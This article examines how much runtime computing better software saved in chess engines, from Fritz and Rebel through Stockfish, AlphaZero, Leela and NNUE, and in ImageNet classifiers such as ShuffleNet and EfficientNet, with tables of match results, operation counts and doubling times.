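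Hardware improved more slowly. Good home computers became eight times faster over the same years, doubling in speed every 32 months. That speed-up closed a gap of 189 Elo points, which hippke used to estimate that hardware accounts for 30% to 50% of the Elo gain.

The 32-fold figure can be checked against the rating gap. On the CCRL list the two versions are 379 points apart, so the computing ratio should be

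ratio = 2^(379 / e)

where e is the number of points per doubling. With e at the customary 70, the ratio is about 43. With e at 99, close to the average for the middle rows of the Stockfish 8 table, it is about 14. The measured 32 lies between them and corresponds to 76 points per doubling.

If the first three doublings closed 189 points and all five closed 379, the first three were worth 63 points each and the last two were worth 95 each. Gains per doubling should shrink as an engine gets more computing, but here they grow. The most likely reason is that the 379 comes from games against many engines and the other two results come from direct tests, so the two kinds of result aren't on the same scale.

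All the games also lasted 30 seconds or less, and hippke only assumed that longer ones would give the same result. Stockfish has used a neural network in its evaluation since version 12, and the 32-fold saving doesn't include the considerable computing its developers used to train the network in Stockfish 13.

### An engine from the 1990s

Only versions of Fritz from 2001 or later can communicate with modern testing software, so to go back further, hippke used Rebel 6.0, a program from a family that won a world championship in 1992. He ran it overnight against the current Stockfish on a modern computer, and Stockfish won all 1,000 games.

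Rebel lost every game, so the match sets only a lower limit on the rating gap, somewhere above 1,100 points. Rebel 6 was rated 2415 on a 90 MHz Pentium and Stockfish 13 was rated 3544, a difference of 1,129 points. hippke estimated that Rebel would draw one game in about 2,200. The standard Elo formula gives closer to one in 330, but even at that rate a thousand games would produce only about three draws. Rebel was running on a far faster machine than the Pentium behind its rating, so the result hints that the extra speed did little for it.

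Kai Laskos ran into the same problem in 2012. modolief (2022) recalls in *20 years of Computer Chess* that Laskos played Houdini 3 against Shredder 7.04, the top engine of ten years before, and Houdini won 99.5 to 0.5. The usual remedy is to slow the newer engine until it loses a reasonable number of games. This measures the gain at the old level of play, but it doesn't carry out the second of Christiano's matches.

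Using hippke's graphs, Christiano later reported that modern software could have won the 1995 world championship with about one-fiftieth of the computing that Fritz used. He chose Stockfish 8 as the modern engine because it has no neural network, and he wanted to leave out the effect of computing used in development. A 50-fold gain over 20 years is 5.6 doublings, or about one every three and a half years.

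Modern hardware would have reduced the cost of winning by "way more than 1000x", which is at least ten doublings over the same period. On this measure, software progress looked several times less important than hardware progress, even though investment in chess software had grown much faster. Christiano applied this to the question of AI projects pulling ahead of one another. He concluded that a chess team in 1995 with software from 20 years in the future could have spent 50 times less on computing than the leader and still won.

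He also said that neither he nor hippke had written the experiment up, so outsiders can't check the thinking times or the memory settings. Other figures allow a rough check. Rebel 6 played at 2415 on the 90 MHz Pentium, and in the table, Stockfish 8 reaches that rating with about 16,000 nodes per move. On such a Pentium, recent versions of Stockfish examine between 7,000 and 12,000 nodes a second, or 1.3 to 2.2 million in a three-minute move. Stockfish would thus need 85 to 140 times less time than Rebel. This calculation mixes two rating lists, but the result is the same order of magnitude as Christiano's figure of 50.

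### Why the ranking reverses at modern levels

Christiano reversed the ranking when the question was how much hardware and software each help to reach the performance of 2015 instead of 1995. Software then looked far more important than hardware, "because you basically just can't scale old algorithms up to modern performance".

The Stockfish 8 table shows how this can happen. To measure the gain at the old level, the tester reduces the new engine's computing. On this steep part of its curve, each halving lowers its rating by 200 or 300 points, so even a 1,000-point lead disappears after a handful of halvings and the measured saving is modest. To measure the gain at the modern level, the tester increases the old engine's computing, along the flat part of its curve. If each doubling there adds 30 points, closing a 300-point gap takes ten doublings, or about a thousand times the computing. If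 the gains keep shrinking, the old engine may never catch up.

One commenter on Christiano's result put this into a formula after looking at the graph. Suppose an engine's rating rises with the logarithm of the logarithm of its computing, and that better software adds a constant number of points a year. If computing grows exponentially, its logarithm grows in step with time t, and the yearly gain becomes, with constants left out,

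yearly gain = 1 / t + 1

The first term is hardware's contribution and the second is software's. Hardware contributes more before t = 1. After that, software contributes more, and hardware's contribution keeps shrinking. The commenter offered this as a guess at how the history went, but it explains why a single split between hardware and software for chess can't be right for both 1990 and 2020.

Tests of old engines on modern computers mostly show large savings. In the most striking one, *Stockfish 11 at 120k nodes per move* (2020), Roman Zhukov played a version of Stockfish from April 2020, before it used a neural network, against Fruit 2.1 from June 2005, a strong engine of its day. Both ran on one core of the same processor. Fruit got 140 minutes per game plus 40 seconds per move, and Stockfish got 8 seconds per game plus 0.04 seconds per move. Fruit examined about 275 million nodes per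 move and Stockfish 187,000.

Stockfish won 52 of the 100 games, drew 37 and lost 11 in a match that took five days of computing. It used about 1/1,100 of Fruit's time and still finished 151 Elo points ahead, so it would have needed even less time to play Fruit evenly. The time needed therefore halved more than ten times in just under 15 years, or at least once every 18 months on average. Meloni's test also suggests a large saving. If his copy of Fruit ran at the speed Zhukov recorded, it examined about 50 million nodes per move, over 500 times as many as Stockfish 13 needed.

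The table below lists the direct comparisons, including Silver's match between Komodo 8 on a phone and Deep Shredder 10 on a PC.

| Older engine | Newer engine | Computing saved | Unit | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fritz (1995) on its championship machine | Stockfish 8 (2016) | about 50-fold | computing cost | 3.5 years |
| Stockfish 3 (2013) | Stockfish 13 (2021) | 32-fold | time | 19 months |
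| Deep Shredder 10 (2006) on a 2014 PC | Komodo 8 (2014) | over 50-fold | speed of machine | 17 months or less |
| Fruit 2.1 (2005) with 140 minutes a game | Stockfish, April 2020 | over 1,100-fold | time | 18 months or less |
| Stockfish 1.0 (2008) with 90 minutes a game | Stockfish 17.1 (2025) | about 24,000-fold | nodes | 14 months |

The last row overstates the saving, because searching a node takes more computing in Stockfish 17.1 than in Stockfish 1.0. If it takes three times as much, the saving is about 8,000-fold and the doubling time about 15 months.

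Fritz is the outlier and the only engine in the table that ran on a computer of its own time, which fits Christiano's argument. But the rows differ in period as well as in level of play, and software may have improved faster after 2005 than before. The Stockfish project, for example, began only in 2008. None of these tests measures the saving for one pair of engines at several levels, from a 1995 PC to a modern one, which would be needed to separate the two explanations.

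Rating gaps don't give a reliable estimate of the computing saved, because the result depends heavily on how many points each doubling of computing adds. Banks noted in *Progress over the last 18 years* (December 2024) that the single-processor version of Stockfish was about 950 points above Spike 1.1, which won the first CCRL amateur championship in 2006. That gap implies that Stockfish needs about 12,000 times less computing to match Spike if each doubling adds 70 points, but only about 700 times less if each adds 100. Both 70 and 100 points are plausible somewhere between the two engines' levels.

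### Did the programmers adapt to faster machines?

Large savings at modern levels could come from adaptation, Christiano's third factor, so it matters whether new engines also play well with little computing. In 2016 Hyatt argued that faster hardware had made possible improvements that were not feasible on slow machines, including ideas he had rejected in 1995 because they needed too much computing.

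A programmer posting as syzygy answered him in *Computer chess progress over say the last 20 years?* Developers test their changes in thousands of extremely fast games because slow ones would take too long. In a fast game on a modern computer, an engine searches about as many nodes per move as it would in a tournament game on a machine 100 times slower. The developers had therefore unintentionally tuned their engines for the hardware of 20 years earlier.

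Hyatt replied that nobody was checking which ideas to tone down or drop at such speeds. He said that singular extensions, in which an engine searches a move more deeply if it is much better than the alternatives, were not so good in very fast games. Uri Blass answered that the Stockfish team accepts only changes that work in fast games, and that singular extensions had passed that test.

The Stockfish 8 results fit syzygy's argument only down to a certain search size. According to hippke, programmers have reasons to optimise both for the few million nodes per move used in testing and for the many millions used in championships, but he thought nobody was optimising for smaller searches. A 1995 PC could run Stockfish at 1 or 2 million nodes per three-minute move, which is near the tested range. Stockfish matches Rebel 6 with 16,000 nodes, far below that range, and a version built for such small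 searches might do better. If so, Christiano's 50-fold gain underestimates what good programmers could do at the 1995 level.

A member of the same forum ran modern software on something like the old hardware by installing Stockfish 6 on a home internet modem with 16 megabytes of memory, where it examined about 4,200 nodes a second. He played it against MChess, a commercial program of the 1990s, which examined 300,000 a second on a PC. Stockfish scored 12.5 out of 14 despite a 71-fold disadvantage in speed. Fourteen games is a small sample, and the two programs' nodes aren't equivalent, but the new engine clearly didn't need a fast machine or a large memory to beat the older one.

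The argument about memory resumed in October 2025 in *The future of computer chess* (2025), where the subject was Zhukov's match. Christopher Whittington, another engine author, held that large memories and speed had enabled most of the progress. He said a fair test would give Stockfish 64 kilobytes for its tables, though he granted that it would probably still win. In response, syzygy pointed out that his own PC had 2 gigabytes in 2005, that a single processor core had probably become less than ten times faster by 2020, and that Stockfish had won with a 1,000-fold time handicap. Zhukov's settings support syzygy on memory, since Stockfish had 8 megabytes for its hash table and Fruit had 256.

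Whittington had a better point about how the improvements came about. syzygy himself agreed that hardware had enabled them, by bringing programmers together over the internet and by letting them test each change in very large numbers of fast games. Runtime compute includes neither of these. The savings in Zhukov's match would have been available on a 2005 PC, but a programmer in 2005 could not have bought the amount of testing that led to them.

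Memory matters more for the newest engines. hippke found that the size of the hash table changes Stockfish's rating by only a few points, but a commenter on Christiano's proposal pointed out that the neural network in Stockfish 12 and later needs more memory than a typical PC had in 1997. Those versions therefore can't play the first of Christiano's matches on the original machine.

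## What did neural networks change about the efficiency of chess engines?

Until 2017 the strongest chess engines searched many millions of positions for each move and scored them with rules that people had written. Neural networks let developers do part of that work in advance by training a network once, so the engine needs less computing for each move. Training increases development compute, and a figure for the runtime saving leaves out this increase.

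### AlphaZero

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert et al., 2017) described AlphaZero, a program from Google's DeepMind that learned chess from the rules alone. For each position it is given, AlphaZero's neural network returns a probability for each move and an estimate of the game's expected result. The engine uses both in a Monte Carlo tree search. In each simulation it follows a line of moves, favoring those that the network rates as likely, that have led to good positions so far and that it has seldom tried. When it reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the engine updates the average evaluation of every move along the line. After the simulations, it plays the move it has tried most often.

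AlphaZero trained by playing 44 million games against itself, using a search of 800 simulations to choose each move. Training adjusted the network to predict each game's result and to give high probabilities to the moves the search had preferred. The network thus learned to guess in one evaluation what 800 simulations would have found, and the search in later games started from this better guess.

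AlphaZero trained for nine hours, using 5,000 of Google's TPU chips to play the training games and 64 newer ones to adjust the network. The games alone used 45,000 chip-hours. AlphaZero then played 100 games against Stockfish 8 on a machine with four TPUs, at one minute per move. It won 28 and drew 72, a lead of 100 Elo points. If the match used the same kind of chip as the training games, those games took as much computing as 675,000 moves at the match's pace, or about 11,000 games of 60 moves.

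AlphaZero examined 80,000 positions a second and Stockfish 70 million. This doesn't mean AlphaZero used 875 times less computing, because its large network took far more work to evaluate each position and the two programs ran on different kinds of chips. Stockfish may also have played below its best because its hash table had only one gigabyte of memory, or about two bits for each of the roughly 4.2 billion positions it examined per move. About two years after the match, Stockfish 11 was some 150 Elo points stronger than Stockfish 8 without using a neural network.

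AlphaZero benefited more from extra thinking time than Stockfish did. Silver and colleagues suggested that Monte Carlo search averages over many evaluations, so the network's errors tend to cancel, while alpha-beta search passes the largest errors up to the final choice.

### Leela on slow computers

Volunteers train the open-source engine Leela Chess Zero by AlphaZero's method. In *Measuring hardware overhang*, hippke estimated that Leela would reach about 3000 Elo on a 200 MHz Pentium at tournament pace, and that Stockfish 8 would reach the same level with about half the computation. He found that neural-network engines scaled "considerably worse" to slow machines, especially without a graphics chip. Some old computers could not hold the network in memory.

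He put it more mildly in a 2021 comment on *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, saying that Leela's rating rises with computing power much as a traditional engine's does, with slightly better results at the high end and worse ones at the low end. A factor of two is small compared with the savings between old and new engines, and it depends on an estimate of how fast Leela would run on an old chip. But which design is better seems to depend on how much computing power the engine gets, so comparing them only on modern machines would overrate what Leela's method could have done in the 1990s.

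### How much search does extra training replace?

Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured the trade-off between training and runtime compute in Hex, a game in which two players place stones to connect opposite sides of a board. Hex has simple rules and gets harder as the board grows, so Jones could run many experiments with little compute. He used AlphaZero's method to train about 200 networks, ranging from a single neuron to eight layers of 1,024 neurons, on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. He saved 2,800 snapshots during training, and each pair he compared played 1,024 games. He set the rating of perfect play at zero, using MoHex, which plays perfectly on boards of these sizes.

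Between random and perfect play, ten times as much training compute added about 500 Elo points, or 150 per doubling. Jones then varied the search at runtime from 1 to 512 positions per move, having used 64 in training. On the 9×9 board, a player with ten times the training compute could reach the same rating with about 15 times less runtime compute. Since log₁₀ 15 is 1.18, this means that at a fixed rating

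runtime compute ∝ (training compute)^(−1.18)

For example, one of Jones's networks for the 9×9 board needs about 500,000 operations to evaluate a position. Suppose that after 10¹⁵ operations of training it reaches some rating by searching 300 positions per move, which takes 150 million operations. With 10¹⁶ operations of training, it would need only 20 positions and 10 million operations. The extra training costs 9 × 10¹⁵ operations and saves 1.4 × 10⁸ per move, so it pays for itself after

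9 × 10¹⁵ / (1.4 × 10⁸) ≈ 64 million moves

The developers of an engine with many users should train more, but someone who wants to play only a few thousand games should search more instead. Training can also replace only so much search. Another tenfold increase in training would reduce the search to 1.3 positions per move, and the engine has to evaluate at least one.

Jones had expected the same improvement in play to take much less compute at runtime than in training, and was surprised that one could replace the other so easily. His explanation was that a search at runtime has to find a good move in only one position, whereas training has to improve the network for every position it might be given.

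The ratio of 10 to 15 comes from one simple game on small boards, so it is not an estimate for chess. Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, trained similar players on Connect Four and Pentago and applied the resulting formula to AlphaZero. If the formula holds for chess, networks up to 100 times larger would have played better after the same amount of training. But a larger network takes longer to evaluate each position, which can cancel the benefit under a time limit. The best network for a given amount of training is therefore usually not the one that needs the least computation per move.

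### A small network for an ordinary processor

Silver and colleagues noted in 2017 that alpha-beta engines with neural networks had been unable to compete with engines that used faster, handwritten evaluation. That changed in August 2020, when Stockfish's developers added NNUE, an "efficiently updatable neural network" first used in shogi, or Japanese chess. Stockfish kept its alpha-beta search but now used the network to score positions.

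Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* explains that the developers trained the network on scores from moderate-depth searches of millions of positions. The network therefore learns to predict the score such a search would give, and it runs fast.

1. **Most of the input is zero.** The network describes the board twice, once from each side. Each description has one input for every combination of the king's square, a kind of piece and that piece's square. The Chess Programming Wiki gives the number for Stockfish 14 as 64 × 11 × 64 = 45,056 per side. A chessboard holds at most 32 pieces, so no more than 32 of these inputs are on at any time, and the engine can ignore the rest.

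2. **A move changes little.** In the 2020 network, which *Stockfish NNUE* describes, the first layer turns each side's inputs into 256 numbers. Each input has its own list of 256 weights, and the layer's output is the sum of the lists for the inputs that are on. When a knight moves, one input switches off and another switches on, so the engine subtracts one list and adds another. That makes 1,024 additions and subtractions for both sides, compared with about 15,000 to add everything up again with 30 pieces on the board. A king move costs more, because every input on that side depends on the king's square.

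3. **The arithmetic uses small whole numbers.** The engine stores the first layer's output as 16-bit integers and uses 8-bit integers in much of the rest. A processor with 256-bit vector instructions can add sixteen 16-bit numbers at once, so the knight move takes about 64 such additions.

NNUE's remaining layers reduce the 512 numbers to 32, then to another 32, and then to a single score, which takes about 17,400 multiplications. Jones gives 2 billion operations, roughly 100,000 times as many, for one evaluation by ELF OpenGo, an open copy of AlphaZero's design for Go. NNUE is small enough that an engine using it can search tens of millions of positions a second on a large machine without a graphics chip.

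The developers tested the new neural network evaluation against the old one, giving both equal time. Over 60,000 games on one processor thread, with ten seconds per game plus a tenth of a second per move, the network was 93 Elo points stronger. With eight threads and twice the time, it was 89 points stronger over 40,000 games. The margin of error was about two points in each test.

Stockfish with the network won despite examining far fewer positions. Lichess, a free chess site, found that on middle-aged processors Stockfish examined 2.25 million positions with the network for every 4 million without it. Copeland, in *Stockfish Absorbs NNUE, Claims 100 Elo Point Improvement*, likewise reported that the network cut the speed by about half, to more than 50 million positions a second. If each doubling of computing adds 70 Elo points, the slowdown Lichess measured lowered Stockfish's rating by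 about 58 points, so with equal numbers of positions its lead would have been about 150.

If each doubling of computing time adds 70 to 100 points, the 93-point lead means that the engine needed 1.9 to 2.5 times less time to reach the same strength. Stockfish's efficiency doubled about every 19 months between 2013 and 2021, so this one change was worth about one and a half to two years of progress. The saving was probably larger in the second test, which gave nearly the same lead with 16 times as much computing, because each doubling adds fewer points at that level. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) compiled an efficiency record for 2013 to 2024, in which the change appears as a jump in 2020.

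### Stockfish from 2020 to 2026

Stockfish 12, the first release with a neural network, was about 130 Elo points stronger than Stockfish 11 (Doggers, *Stockfish 12 Released, 130 Elo Points Stronger*). The Stockfish team has since reported smaller gains, each measured in matches against an earlier release.

| Release | Date | Gain | Measured against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish 16 | June 2023 | up to 50 | Stockfish 15 |
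| Stockfish 17 | September 2024 | up to 46 | Stockfish 16 |
| Stockfish 18 | January 2026 | up to 46 | Stockfish 17 |
| Stockfish 19 | September 2026 | up to 44 | Stockfish 18 |

The last three rows add up to at most 136 points in a little over three years, or 43 a year. The Stockfish team reported about 80 a year for the five years to Stockfish 14, released in July 2021. Progress looks much slower in Elo, partly because of draws, but not when measured by the computing saved. The team says that Stockfish 17 can analyse games at least six times faster than Stockfish 14 at roughly the same quality. A six-fold gain in 38 months is one doubling every 15 months, slightly faster than the 19 months from Stockfish 3 to Stockfish 13. The comparison is inexact because the quality was only roughly equal, and the level of play was higher than in the older comparison.

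During these years the developers kept adjusting how much computation to use on each position. Soon after adding the network, they limited it to positions where the two sides had similar material and used the faster handwritten rules elsewhere, which gained about 20 points. Stockfish 16.1 dropped the handwritten rules and added a second, smaller network. Stockfish 19 dropped the small network too, because it had led to bad play in some positions. According to the developer's change log in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260819-1620* (2026), the main network introduced in August 2026 was a little slower than the one it replaced but won in very long games. With less time per move, the faster network might still be better. Some of the recent gain therefore comes from adapting to large amounts of computing, Christiano's third factor.

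Leela, Stockfish's opponent in most of the major tournament finals around 2023, also helped make Stockfish more efficient. Leela's team supplied billions of positions with Leela's evaluations, and Stockfish's developers combined them with billions of their own to train the network for Stockfish 14. For Stockfish 19, they used hundreds of billions of positions, all scored by a strong Leela network. The large network takes a lot of computation, but Stockfish needs it only for training. During a game, Stockfish runs a small network that learned from the large one and needs much less computation on a user's processor.

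### Should trained engines count?

No chess team of 1995 could have done this kind of preparation. ELF OpenGo's network takes 2 billion operations per position, so scoring 100 billion positions once with a network that size would take 2 × 10²⁰ operations. A 90 MHz Pentium doing one operation per clock tick would need about 70,000 years, and the developers would still have to train the small network. Memory would have been a problem too, since the first layer of Stockfish 14, with 520 numbers per side instead of 256, takes about 47 megabytes at two bytes per weight.

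Christiano left trained networks out of his comparison because he wanted to learn how much software improves when people put more research into it. He warned that knowledge produced on large computers "could significantly overstate the returns of human R&D".

One commenter replied that a test excluding trained networks would leave out most of what matters for forecasting AI and be of little use for understanding AI systems that depend on training. His example was KataGo, an open-source Go engine. Running on a single processor core and looking at one position per move, it holds a rank of 5 dan, a strong amateur level, on an online Go server. Older engines can't reach that rank even on large computing clusters. He attributed the improvement mainly to hardware that had made neural networks practical, since the search methods were old.

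Christiano agreed that this would follow if progress in neural networks was unrelated to progress in other software, but he had seen no evidence of that. If doubling research effort doubled performance in several different fields, he would expect something similar for neural networks. If such returns were rare, he would doubt that they would last in AI.

Excluding networks makes sense for Christiano's question because the post-2020 gains mix new ideas with a large increase in development compute. One of the ideas is to update the network's first layer after each move, which a programmer could have done on a slow machine with a smaller network. But the value of the weights comes largely from the compute used for Leela's self-play and for scoring billions of positions. The whole gain, including the part from training, matters to someone who wants to know how much compute a move of a given quality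 takes today.

Excluding neural networks still leaves some development compute, because older versions of Stockfish also depended on mass testing that a 1995 team could not have afforded.

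## How far did the computing needed to classify an ImageNet picture fall?

Hernandez and Brown mainly studied training, but they also briefly compared how much computing classifiers need to run. ShuffleNet needed 18 times less than AlexNet, a doubling of efficiency every 15 months. In 2019, Google's EfficientNet-b0 matched the accuracy of ResNet-50, a 2015 network, with a tenth of the operations. That gain took three and a half years, a doubling every 13 months. ResNet-50's top-5 accuracy was 92.9%, well above AlexNet's 79.1%.

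Hernandez and Brown (2020) call their analysis of running classifiers a "shallow investigation" because they have far fewer data points for it than for training, where they found a 44-fold gain. Their estimate also depends on small choices, such as the release date used for ResNet-50. *Compute and Energy Consumption Trends in Deep Learning Inference* (Desislavov, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo, 2021) dates it to December 2015, which fits a tenfold gain over three and a half years, or a doubling every 13 months. OpenAI's public list of efficiency records gives January 2015, and with that date the same tenfold gain implies a doubling time of 16 months.

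### The gain depends on the starting network

ShuffleNet comes in several sizes, so it can also be matched with old networks other than AlexNet. The first three rows of the table below use operation counts and error rates from Zhang and colleagues, who count a multiplication and an addition together as one operation. The ResNet-50 figures come from Desislavov and colleagues, who count the two separately, so their operation count is halved here.

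| Older network | Operations (millions) | Top-1 error | ShuffleNet's operations (millions) | ShuffleNet's top-1 error | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (2012) | 720 | 42.8% | 38 | 41.6% | 19-fold |
| GoogLeNet (2014) | 1,500 | 31.3% | 140 | 32.4% | 11-fold |
| VGG-16 (2014) | 15,300 | 28.5% | 292 | 28.5% | 52-fold |
| ResNet-50 (2015) | 3,800 | 24.7% | 527 | 24.7% | 7-fold |

The AlexNet row shows the published 18-fold gain, which Zhang and colleagues rounded down. GoogLeNet and VGG-16 came out in the same month, but the saving over VGG-16 is nearly five times the saving over GoogLeNet. VGG-16 used ten times as many operations as GoogLeNet to remove about three points of error, so its operation count was easy to improve on. Over those 34 months, efficiency doubled every six months measured from VGG-16 and every ten months measured from GoogLeNet. The fairest starting point is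 the network that needed the fewest operations to reach a given accuracy at the time. AlexNet qualifies because no other network matched its accuracy in 2012.

The ResNet-50 row suggests that most of the tenfold saving at that level of accuracy had been achieved two years before EfficientNet. The row combines figures from two sources, but their error rates match to a tenth of a percentage point, and both were measured by evaluating each picture once.

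AlexNet's designers cut ten overlapping crops out of each test picture, ran the network on all of them and averaged the answers. This raises accuracy but takes ten times the computing, and papers usually report the operations for one pass. Pairing ten-crop accuracy with one-crop operations would therefore understate AlexNet's computing tenfold, so Desislavov and colleagues use only one-crop results. They also count operations at the picture size each network used in testing, since larger pictures take more computing.

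Accuracy also rose among networks that needed about the same amount of computing. Desislavov and colleagues list several that use about as many operations as AlexNet, which got 56.5% of pictures right on its first guess. MobileNet reached 70.6% in 2017, MobileNetV2 74.7% in 2018, and EfficientNet-B1 79.1% in 2019. The error fell by half in seven years with no increase in operations. NoisyStudent-B1 then reached 81.5% with the same number of operations as EfficientNet-B1, because its developers trained it on extra data. As with Stockfish's neural network, part of the saving at runtime came from more work beforehand.

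### Splitting a convolution in two

Most of the savings came from redesigning the convolution layer. An image classifier stores a picture as a grid with several numbers, called channels, at each position. The input has three channels, for red, green and blue. Deeper layers often have hundreds, each measuring how strongly some pattern appears at that position. A convolution layer computes new channels from old ones by sliding a small window over the grid.

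Suppose the window is K positions wide and K high, the layer has M input channels and N output channels, and the grid is H by W. To compute one output number, the layer multiplies every number in the window, in all M channels, by a weight and adds the results, which takes K² × M operations. It does this for N channels at H × W positions:

standard convolution = K² × M × N × H × W

A depthwise separable convolution does the job in two steps. In the depthwise step, the layer slides a separate window over each channel and leaves the channels unmixed, which costs K² × M × H × W. In the pointwise step, it mixes the channels at each position with a window of one by one, which costs M × N × H × W. Dividing the sum of the two by the cost of a standard convolution cancels M, H and W:

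(K² × M + M × N) / (K² × M × N) = 1/N + 1/K²

With a 3 by 3 window and 256 output channels, a depthwise separable layer needs 1/256 + 1/9, or 0.115, of the operations in a standard layer, which is about 8.7 times fewer. On a 14 by 14 grid with 256 channels in and out, the standard layer takes 116 million operations, while the separable layer takes 0.45 million for the depthwise step and 12.8 million for the pointwise step.

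A standard layer can learn a different spatial pattern for every pairing of an input channel with an output channel, while the separable layer has one spatial pattern per input channel and can only combine the results in different proportions. Networks lose some accuracy per layer as a result, but designers can use part of the saved computation to add layers or channels and still get a better balance of accuracy and computation.

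MobileNet, which uses this layer, shows roughly what the technique achieved on its own. One version needs 41 million operations and has a top-1 error of 49.4%, while a larger one needs 149 million and has an error of 36.3%. AlexNet's 42.8% is about halfway between them, which suggests that a MobileNet of about 80 million operations would match AlexNet, a ninefold reduction. This is close to 8.7 partly by luck, because the two networks differ in other ways too.

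### Groups and shuffling

After the split, the pointwise step accounts for 97% of the arithmetic, so the next saving had to come from there. Zhang and colleagues found that pointwise convolutions took 93.4% of the operations in each block of ResNeXt, a 2016 network that had already reduced the computation in its 3 by 3 layers.

Their remedy was grouped convolution, which AlexNet's designers had used to divide their network between two graphics chips. The layer divides its M input channels into g groups and computes each output channel from only the M/g channels in its own group, which reduces the computation by a factor of g. But if a designer stacks several such layers, no information passes between groups, and the network behaves like several thin networks running side by side.

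ShuffleNet rearranges the channels between grouped layers. If six channels are in three groups, numbered 1 2, 3 4 and 5 6, the shuffle writes them as three rows of two and reads them off by column, which gives 1 3, 5 2 and 4 6. Each group in the next layer then holds channels from two of the old groups. With enough channels per group, each new group gets some from all of them. The shuffle only moves numbers around and needs no arithmetic.

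Zhang and colleagues count the operations at each grid position for a block with c channels at its ends and m in its narrower middle. A ResNet-style block takes 2cm + 9m² operations, and a ShuffleNet block with g groups takes 2cm/g + 9m. With 240 channels at the ends, 60 in the middle and three groups, the ResNet-style block takes 61,200 operations and the ShuffleNet block takes 10,140, about a sixth as many.

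ShuffleNet used the computation saved by grouping to add channels. With a limit of 38 million operations, a network of ResNet blocks could have 192 channels in its last stage, one of depthwise separable blocks without groups could have 288, and ShuffleNet could have 576. Their errors were 48.8%, 45.1% and 41.6%, respectively. Only ShuffleNet matched AlexNet's 42.8%, so the 18-fold reduction in computation at this size depended on the groups. The shuffle mattered about as much. With eight groups, removing it raised the error from 42.3% to 48.1%.

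### Search and scaling

EfficientNet-b0 combined these kinds of layers with two further methods. One is architecture search, the automated testing of many candidate designs. To get an efficient network, developers score each candidate partly on the resources needed to run it, which EfficientNet's search measured by counting operations. The search can then find, for instance, that a wider window justifies its extra computation in one stage of the network but not in another, which would take people a long time to work out by hand.

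The other method, compound scaling, deals with how to make a network larger or smaller. A designer can change the depth d (the number of layers), the width w (the number of channels) or the resolution r of the picture. From the cost of a convolution,

operations ∝ d × w² × r²

Doubling a network's width quadruples its operations because it doubles both the input and the output channels. Doubling the resolution does the same because it doubles both the height and the width of the grid. With four times the operations, a designer could make the network four times deeper or twice as wide, or feed it pictures with twice the resolution. Increasing any one of these alone soon stops helping. A sharper picture shows finer detail, so the network needs more channels to describe it and more layers for its later stages to take in the whole scene. Compound scaling raises depth, width and resolution together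 in fixed proportions.

Hernandez and Brown applied EfficientNet's balanced scaling in reverse, shrinking ResNet-50 by a factor of 1.4 in depth, 1.2 in width and 1.3 in resolution. By the formula, this cuts the operations per picture about 3.4-fold. The smaller network needed 2.1 times less computing to train to AlexNet's accuracy. Part of any saving at a low level of accuracy therefore comes from using a smaller network, since one built for high accuracy does more work than an easier target requires. They also cite a result from the EfficientNet paper in which balanced scaling was at least five times as efficient as cruder ways of enlarging a network.

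How much each idea contributed to the runtime gain is uncertain. Hernandez and Brown credit sparser layers, normalisation of the numbers passing between layers, shortcut connections, scaling and architecture search, but they were explaining the fall in training compute and relied mostly on indirect evidence. They estimate that ShuffleNet needed 1.8 times as much compute as EfficientNet to train to AlexNet's accuracy. The ablations in the ShuffleNet paper give more direct evidence about runtime compute, though they cover only that network.

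### Did fewer operations take less time?

On a phone, most of the reduction in computation carried over to running time. Zhang and colleagues reported that ShuffleNet ran about 13 times as fast as AlexNet. The speed-up was 12-fold for pictures of the standard size, which took AlexNet 184 milliseconds and the small ShuffleNet 15.2, and 14-fold for the largest pictures. The 18-fold reduction in computation is for a ShuffleNet with four groups, which is slightly more accurate than AlexNet. Zhang and colleagues timed a version with three groups because versions with more groups ran inefficiently in their code. Its error of 43.2% is slightly worse than AlexNet's.

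ShuffleNet performed 2.5 million operations per millisecond and AlexNet 3.9 million. Zhang and colleagues found that cutting ShuffleNet's operation count fourfold usually made it only about 2.6 times faster. They also found that adding squeeze-and-excitation modules, which strengthen or weaken whole channels depending on the picture, raised the count from 524 million to 527 million operations and lowered the error by 1.6 points. However, networks with these modules usually ran 25% to 40% slower.

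The gap was much wider on graphics chips. *The Efficiency Misnomer* (Dehghani, Arnab and colleagues, 2021) compared published classifiers on an Nvidia V100. EfficientNets had the best accuracy for a given number of operations, but Swin Transformers, which use the attention mechanism familiar from language models, had the best accuracy for a given speed. At similar operation counts, EfficientNet was slower than both Swin and RegNet, another family of convolutional networks.

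Lavin (2024), in *On the Efficiency of Convolutional Neural Networks*, put numbers on the difference using an Nvidia A5000 graphics chip. He compared a network's actual running time with the time it would take if the chip worked at its peak speed throughout:

share of peak speed used = (operations / peak speed) / actual time

The table shows three networks with nearly equal top-1 accuracy. ConvNeXt is a 2022 design that became popular for its speed, and Lavin designed ConvFirst. The times are for a batch of 128 pictures.

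| Network | Top-1 accuracy | Operations per picture (billions) | Time per batch | Share of peak speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B4 | 82.9% | 4.5 | 203.7 ms | 7.4% |
| ConvNeXt Tiny | 82.7% | 7.4 | 80.6 ms | 30.6% |
| ConvFirst Tiny | 82.8% | 3.2 | 24.1 ms | 44.7% |

EfficientNet-B4 needs 40% fewer operations than ConvNeXt Tiny but takes two and a half times as long. Across the sizes Lavin tested, EfficientNet used between 5% and 8% of the chip's peak speed. Older networks made of standard 3 by 3 convolutions had come much closer to peak speed, and one straightforward program for them reached 96% of it on an Nvidia chip of the time.

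These measurements suggest that EfficientNet-b0's tenfold saving in operations over ResNet-50 may have brought a much smaller speed-up on a graphics chip. If EfficientNet-b0 uses about the same share of peak speed as the slightly larger B1 (5.2%), and ResNet-50 uses the same share as the largest ConvNeXt in the test (35%), the speed-up is only about 1.5 times. This is a rough guess, since Lavin's results do not include ResNet-50, but it agrees with his remark that EfficientNet ran slower than many older models on such chips.

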